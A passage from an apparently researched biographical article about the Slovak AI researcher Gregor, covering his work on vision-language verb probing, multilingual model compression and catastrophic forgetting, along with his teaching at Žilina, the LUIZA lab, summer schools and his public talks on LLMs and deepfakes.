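Beňová and colleagues concluded that the models understand verbs better than earlier work had suggested, but the results support this only partly. On SVO-Probes, the models guessed about 60% of the verbs without a picture, and adding the picture raised this by only 11 to 15 percentage points. Allowing five guesses is also generous, because a model can pass by listing both "walking" and "running" without telling them apart.

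Their case against the matching test depends partly on a difference in averaging. They measured 45–47% accuracy with it, below the 50% expected from chance, while Hendricks and Nematzadeh had reported 60.8% in 2021. The 2021 figure is the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs, while the newer one is the accuracy over all pairs, two-thirds of which did not match. With the 2021 method, the score for the model ViLBERT rises from 46.3% to about 58%. Either way, the models accepted far too many captions. They were right on about 95% of matching pairs but only about 20% of the others.

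Guided masking does not show whether a model can reject a wrong verb. Benova, Gregor and Gatt (2024), in *CV-Probes*, tested this with verbs whose use depends on social knowledge. A woman sitting in the street with a cup may be begging or just having coffee, and only details such as her clothes and the type of cup show which. The researchers chose 27 such verbs, including "beg", "pray" and "vote", and paired pictures of these actions with similar pictures in which the action was not taking place. The table gives the share of correct answers for short captions containing these verbs:

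| | Caption true (she is begging) | Caption false (she is not) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 96.6% | 12.9% |
| BLIP2 | 47.0% | 91.2% |
| BLIP | 75.2% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 94.0% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| People | 98.3% | 79.5% |

FLAVA accepted almost every caption. BLIP2 rejected false captions better than people did, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Benova and colleagues then used 50 samples to estimate how much each word contributed to the decisions. The verb contributed strongly to the match when BLIP wrongly accepted a false caption, but almost nothing when BLIP correctly rejected one, so something else caused those rejections.

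Many of these findings are now dated. The four models in the guided masking study had only about 240 million parameters each, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, came close to human performance on CV-Probes. But LLaVA-NeXT, released the same year, accepted more than half of the false captions.

### Shrinking a model to fit one language

A multilingual model is unnecessarily large for someone who needs only Slovak. In *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025) reduced the size of such models by up to 92%. They worked with Maltese, Slovak and Swahili, using encoder models, which represent text for tasks such as classification but do not write it.

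They first trained the model further on the target language, then removed half of its layers. They trained the smaller model partly to fill in missing words and partly to imitate the full-sized one, a method known as knowledge distillation. Next, they pruned the least important units inside the remaining layers, cut the model's internal embeddings from 768 numbers to as few as 312, and repeated the distillation. Finally, they cut the vocabulary to the 40,000 most frequent words and word pieces of the target language.

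For XLM-R, a model with 279 million parameters, the average score over four tasks and three languages changed as follows:

| Stage | Total reduction | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the language | 0% | 86.5 |
| Half the layers | 15% | 85.1 |
| Pruned layers | 20% | 85.1 |
| Embeddings cut to 312 numbers | 68% | 78.7 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 92% | 78.9 |

Shortening the embeddings caused most of the loss in accuracy, while trimming the vocabulary saved a great deal of space with no measurable loss. Shortening the embeddings less, to 456 numbers each, still gave a total size reduction of 87%, with an average score of 83.3. The last five percentage points of compression reduced accuracy more than all the earlier compression combined.

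An early version of the paper gave the loss as 2–10%, but the published abstract in the ACL Anthology gives 2–10% for moderate compression and 8–13% for maximum compression. Slovak lost much less, with its average over the four tasks falling from 92.3 to 89.6, whereas the Maltese score for recognising names dropped from 69.2 to 37.1.

Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of text used to adapt the teacher, which was largest for Slovak and smallest for Maltese. This is plausible, but three languages are too few to rule out other causes. If they are right, the method works worst for the languages with the least data. They presented the work at a student research workshop in Mumbai in 2025.

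### Adapting models without losing skills

According to KInIT's staff page, Gregor's current work on low-resource languages includes "skill-preserving" adaptation. He also works on reasoning and on reinforcement learning for language models. Reinforcement learning was the subject of his doctorate.

A model trained further on Slovak news, for example, may improve its Slovak but get worse at arithmetic or following instructions, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Parameter Alignment Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Expert Language Models*, link it to how far the model's parameters drift from their old values. Their remedies include freezing some layers and limiting parameter changes without preventing them entirely.

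A common soft restraint adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new language + λ × Σ(new weight − old weight)²

If λ is 1, moving one weight from 0.50 to 0.80 adds a penalty of 0.09, while moving it to 0.55 adds 0.0025, so training favours small adjustments over large ones. A high λ protects old skills but can stop the model from learning the new language properly, so the designer has to balance the two.

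Two of Gregor's interns have worked on this kind of adaptation. Pavol Kebis, a graduate of Comenius University in Bratislava and of Oxford, studied efficient methods in 2024. In 2025 Tomáš Majerčík, from the Slovak University of Technology, studied mechanistic interpretability, which examines what the parts inside a model do. If researchers can find the parts that handle a particular language, they can train only those.

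Gregor's doctoral student Kristína Okasová, who started in 2025 at KInIT and the Brno University of Technology, is studying the limits of language models' ability to reason and carry out procedures. In 2023, Michael Pavlík of Tilburg University worked on reasoning and self-correction as an intern, and in 2024 another intern, Kristína Sásiková of Comenius University, tried to replicate a paper on sentence embeddings.

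dblp's list, last updated in January 2026, also has two 2025 papers by Gregor and KInIT colleagues on more general machine learning. One is about an optimisation method called Overshoot and the other about DelTriC, a clustering method. The bias study appears to be a 2026 conference paper. KInIT lists it in the proceedings of a "19th Conference", probably that of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held in Rabat in March 2026. Another group's paper there, *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) by K, Somani and colleagues, deals with a problem close to Gregor's current one.

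Gregor is on the programme committee of the ACM Multimedia 2026 conference and helps select the tasks for SemEval 2026 and 2027.

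## Teaching, the Žilina AI laboratory and public lectures

Gregor began teaching at the University of Žilina in the summer semester of 2011, the year he finished his Ing. degree. He was still teaching there in the winter semester of 2023, months after his move to KInIT. Gregor lists these courses on his website:

| Course | Semesters | Gregor's part |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | Summer 2011–2015 | Seminars and labs |
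| Expert Systems | Winter 2011–2015 | Labs |
| Artificial Intelligence 1 | Summer 2016–2022 | Labs and some lectures |
| Artificial Intelligence 2 | Winter 2016 and 2017 | Labs |
| Artificial Intelligence | Winter 2022 | Labs |
| Fundamentals of Data Analysis | Winter 2022 | Lectures and seminars |
| Computer Vision | Winter 2022 and 2023 | Lectures and projects, with labs in 2022 |
| Machine Learning | Summer 2023 | Lectures and seminars |

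The first four rows cover two courses, because the department renamed Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems as Artificial Intelligence 1 and 2. For more than a decade, Gregor mostly ran practical classes. He taught courses with regular lectures only after becoming an associate professor, and he taught Machine Learning and the second round of Computer Vision after leaving for KInIT.

### Textbooks and theses

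Gregor spent three years writing his first textbook, *Umelá inteligencia 1* ("Artificial Intelligence 1", 2014), for the department's course. The department already had a textbook from 2005, co-written by Spalek and Janota. Gregor wanted to fill its gaps and to present the methods so that students could easily apply them. He included programs in Matlab and Python, and a Slovak–English glossary to prepare readers for the English literature.

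The book has two long chapters, on fuzzy methods and on neural networks. A fuzzy set is a set that things can partly belong to. Gregor illustrated this by asking how many bites turn an apple into a core. An ordinary set needs a cut-off, such as the eighth bite, but a fuzzy set could give the apple a membership of 0.3 in the set of cores after three bites and 0.8 after eight.

The second chapter explains gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the error. One of Gregor's examples is an error surface shaped like a stretched bowl, E = (2w₁)² + w₂². Its slope is 8w₁ in one direction and 2w₂ in the other, and each step subtracts the slope times a step size. If both weights start at 10 and the step size is 0.24, w₁ jumps to −9.2 and then back to 8.5, while w₂ falls smoothly to 5.2 and then 2.7. A step size of 0.005 stops the jumping, but w₂ is still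 at 3.7 after 100 steps.

Momentum, which the book also covers, adds part of the previous step to the new one, so jumps in opposite directions partly cancel out. If half of each step carries over and the step size is 0.24, both weights get about 29% closer to zero with each step on average. Without momentum, w₁ gets only 8% closer per step.

Gregor then co-wrote three more books with colleagues from the department. Students using the exercise notes *Umelá inteligencia* (Gregor, Hruboš and Nemec, 2017) steered a car in a simple racing game with a fuzzy controller, which works from rules such as "if the car is far to the left, steer hard right". In a later exercise, they used a neural network to control a simulated car. They also filtered spam, solved Sudoku and programmed a player for *piškvorky*, a relative of noughts and crosses.

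The same three wrote *Umelá inteligencia 2: Hlboké učenie* ("Artificial Intelligence 2: Deep Learning") with Spalek, also in 2017. KInIT says Gregor co-authored "the first Slovak deep learning textbook" without giving its title, but this is almost certainly the book. In 2019 Gregor, Janota and Hruboš published a compendium of selected AI methods.

Gregor's website also lists 17 theses he supervised or co-supervised at Žilina, 13 of them at master's level. Martin Vít wrote a bachelor's thesis on artificial players for the number puzzle 2048, then a master's thesis on using deep learning for speech recognition, which had been the subject of Gregor's own bachelor's thesis. Lukáš Slováček simulated road traffic for a master's thesis in 2018, before the joint paper on traffic lights. Five years later, Filip Kalus applied deep reinforcement learning to traffic lights.

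### LUIZA

The Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence of the University of Žilina (LUIZA) dates from 11 April 2019. It belonged to the Institute of Competitiveness and Innovations, where Gregor already worked. KInIT credits him with founding the lab, and LUIZA's staff page lists him as the person responsible for it. The page also lists one other researcher (Lukáš Ďurica), two graduates and a visiting student.

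LUIZA aimed to do original research, connect the university's AI groups, support teaching and popularise the field. Its research interests were close to Gregor's own and included deep learning, reinforcement learning, data analysis and robotics, including language grounding, which links words to things a robot can perceive or do.

The lab wanted to concentrate on teaching what it called "meta-skills", such as reading papers, implementing their methods, discussion and teamwork. LUIZA (2023) cited an estimate by unnamed "leading experts" that knowledge in machine learning has a half-life of about three months. Technical skills alone would therefore be "almost guaranteed to be out-of-date" by the time students graduated.

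The estimated half-life of three months is far too short if taken literally. Only a sixteenth of what a student learns would still be valid after a year, and about one part in 4,000 after a three-year bachelor's degree. Yet gradient descent and backpropagation, which Gregor taught in his 2014 textbook, are still the basis of training neural networks. The estimate makes more sense for particular models and software. The advice does not depend on the exact number, since a graduate who can implement a new paper can catch up without another course.

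LUIZA tried this out in the Machine Learning course in spring 2023. On 28 March, students read about trends in generative AI on their own and then discussed them in class, a format called the flipped classroom. A session on team projects followed on 13 April, and a practical tutorial on exploring data on 25 April. The lab also planned a workshop with young researchers from across Slovakia.

Outside the university, Gregor joined the executive board of the association AI4SK in 2021.

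### The machine-learning summer school

According to KInIT, Gregor began co-organising the University of Žilina's annual Machine Learning Summer School in 2019. The 2020 school opened on 7 September and included specialised lectures by Marek Šuppa and Michal Chovanec.

In 2021 the school moved online and ran from 13 to 17 September. LUIZA organised it with the University of L'Aquila in Italy and the University of Belgrade, its partners in the EU-funded education project Teach4Edu. The organisers held the practical sessions on Remo, a platform where participants sit in small groups at virtual tables.

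The 2022 school was for students, researchers and professionals who wanted to learn the basics of machine learning. It began with two days in Žilina, on 5 and 6 September, and continued, partly online, until the end of November. In total, it amounted to about two university courses. The University of Žilina's *Letná škola strojového učenia @UNIZA / The Machine Learning Summer School @UNIZA* (2022) names Gregor and Milan Straka, of the Faculty of Management Science and Informatics, as the experts responsible. They combined lectures with interactive Python notebooks, in which participants could run and change code between explanations.

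The summer school has continued without Gregor in a named role. The University of Žilina's *Machine Learning Summer School @UNIZA 2026* (2026) lists a five-day programme for 14–18 September, with Straka as the contact. Participants now need some prior knowledge of deep learning and Python. KInIT says that Gregor used to work on the Žilina school and that he co-organises summer and winter schools on language technology at KInIT.

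### From introductions to generative AI, 2019–2023

In *Recent & Upcoming Talks*, Gregor lists 20 lectures, talks and panel discussions from 2019 to 2025, half of them in 2023 and 2024. The first was a two-day introduction to neural networks, embeddings and face clustering in Lappeenranta, Finland, in April 2019. The subject the Scientific Council chose for his habilitation lecture later that year also included embeddings and face clustering. He spoke on the same topics online in November 2020.

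Most of the other early talks were for wider audiences. In June 2019, Gregor gave a talk in Brno titled *Umelá inteligencia, strojové učenie a budúcnosť* ("Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and the Future"). He discussed the causes of the AI boom, its possible good and bad effects, and why both public bodies and companies needed to take AI into account. That November he presented LUIZA at a meeting in Žilina. In early 2020 he spoke about current trends at the Cybernetics & Informatics conference and about why people should know about AI at the university library. In November 2021 he spoke about the effects of AI on people and society.

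Gregor began speaking regularly about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his talk *Challenges in AI and Machine Learning* (2022), at a manufacturing event in Piešťany, he discussed how powerful generative models might help with the field's problems.

In 2023 he also spoke to companies about generative AI. His May talk at the car-parts maker Continental in Zvolen, *Modern AI and Machine Learning*, covered language models and image generation, along with their opportunities, limitations and risks. He gave a similar talk in Košice in June, and in October he spoke in Gbeľany about the pitfalls of current AI and its future impact on industry. The abstracts do not specify the risks. A more technical talk in Košice in September was about learning to recognise fine visual differences from very few examples.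 In November he joined a panel at the CODECON conference in Žilina.

### Large language models in practice

Gregor's position is much clearer in the slides for *Large Language Models in Practice*, his talk at the ITAPA AI & Robotics conference in Bratislava on 12 March 2024. He began with an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When the model was given a plain sentence about mild weather under the label "Normal people", it produced a "Victorian writers" version with the sun "struggling through a haze of cloud". When it was given only the label "Normal people", it made up both versions. Gregor considered this ability a turning point because one model could take on a new task from a short instruction or a few examples, without separate training.

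The practical uses he described were writing code, correcting and restyling text, and answering questions over large collections of documents. A company could, for instance, adapt its texts to its style guide or let staff ask questions about internal rules. He told the audience to check all generated code carefully.

The main problem he raised was hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. Gregor said Microsoft's Bing "hallucinates a lot" and returned to the Victorian writers. He probably meant that the model imitates the form of a good answer just as it imitates a literary style, whether or not the content is true.

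According to the slides, better systems could reduce hallucination to 2–3%, and the key was "decomposition & prior knowledge". Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller steps. For example, to answer a question about holiday rules, a system could find the relevant paragraph, have the model answer only from that paragraph, and then check the answer against it. The paragraph supplies knowledge that the model would otherwise have to guess.

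Gregor did not give a test or a source for the 2–3% on the slide, and the rate would depend heavily on the questions. Even a rate this low adds up over many questions. If errors are independent, someone who asks 20 questions has a 33% chance of getting at least one invented answer at a rate of 2%, and a 46% chance at 3%.

He ended with Slovak, under the heading "Slovakia Is Missing Out!" In his view, OpenAI's models were then the only option for Slovak, and they had several drawbacks:

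- They still wrote imperfect Slovak and were less capable in it than in English.
- Researchers had no access to their internal workings.
- Organisations could not run them on their own computers, which matters for confidential documents.

Gregor called for a sustainable initiative to adapt smaller, state-of-the-art models to Slovak. This was more modest than building a model from scratch, though ITAPA's page on the talk sums it up as a need for "a strong homegrown model". His diagram shows an English model becoming a Slovak one through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The English model already has general knowledge and skills, so it mainly has to learn the language from the Slovak text. This makes the project affordable for a small country, but the new training can damage the model's existing skills, the problem Gregor now works on at KInIT.

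Organisations can now download Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 and run them themselves, which removes the talk's objection about confidential documents. The objection about quality remains, because these models did worse on Slavic languages when KInIT later tested them on Slovak and 19 other languages.

### Education, reasoning and deepfakes

Gregor took part in another panel in Žilina later in March and returned to teaching on 17 April. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Modern Education*, he argued that language models bring new tools and opportunities, as well as changes that educators "cannot afford to ignore". He also saw them as a reason to reconsider which skills students need for problems nobody can yet foresee. His argument is close to LUIZA's case for meta-skills but does not include the three-month half-life.

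A week later, in *LLMs: A Research Perspective* (2024), he described four limitations of language models. They hallucinated, had a limited ability to reason and plan, did not adequately understand the physical world, and lacked compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. A model without compositionality might handle "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the fork" separately but fail to work out where the cup is relative to the fork. Gregor also presented research, including KInIT's, aimed at making the models useful and safe in more situations. His list described the models of early 2024, and reasoning in particular has improved greatly since.

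On 25 July 2024 he gave a talk in Bratislava titled "Deepfake – Ako odlíšiť ilúziu a realitu?" ("How to Tell Illusion from Reality?"), followed by a discussion. A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image, recording or video of something that did not happen. Gregor explained how people generate deepfakes, what types exist and what risks they pose.

One classic method for swapping faces in a video trains a single network to compress pictures of two people into a short code for expression, pose and lighting. Two more networks, one for each person, learn to turn the code back into a picture. If the code from a picture of the first person goes into the second person's network, the result is the second person's face with the first person's expression. The method needs many pictures of both people, which makes politicians and actors easy targets. Newer methods can work from a single photograph.

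Hallucination and deepfakes are the most specific dangers in Gregor's abstracts and slides, which give no view on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.

### More than added data

Gregor gave two talks in 2025 with the same main argument and nearly the same title. In *Low-Resource NLP* (2025), a talk on natural language processing given in Philadelphia on 6 August, he drew on KInIT's work against disinformation and on ways of adapting language models to smaller languages. He argued that progress in machine learning requires more than just increasing amounts of data, because researchers' lack of understanding sometimes severely limits what their models can do.

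He gave the second talk, also titled *Low-Resource NLP* (2025), at the University of Malta on 22 October. He took examples from recent research, then applied them to low-resource languages and explored ways to make adaptation more efficient. The same year, he co-organised LowResNLP, a workshop at the language-technology conference RANLP.

The argument matters most for small languages, where developers cannot simply add data. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to D^−0.1, where *D* is the amount of training text. Halving the error then takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much text. An English project might find some of that text on the web, but that much Maltese text does not exist. A training method that halved the error using the existing text would help as much as a thousandfold increase in data.

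Data still matters, however. Gurgurov and colleagues think a shortage of text explains the weak Maltese results in the compression study. If they are right, a better method can make up for only part of that shortage.
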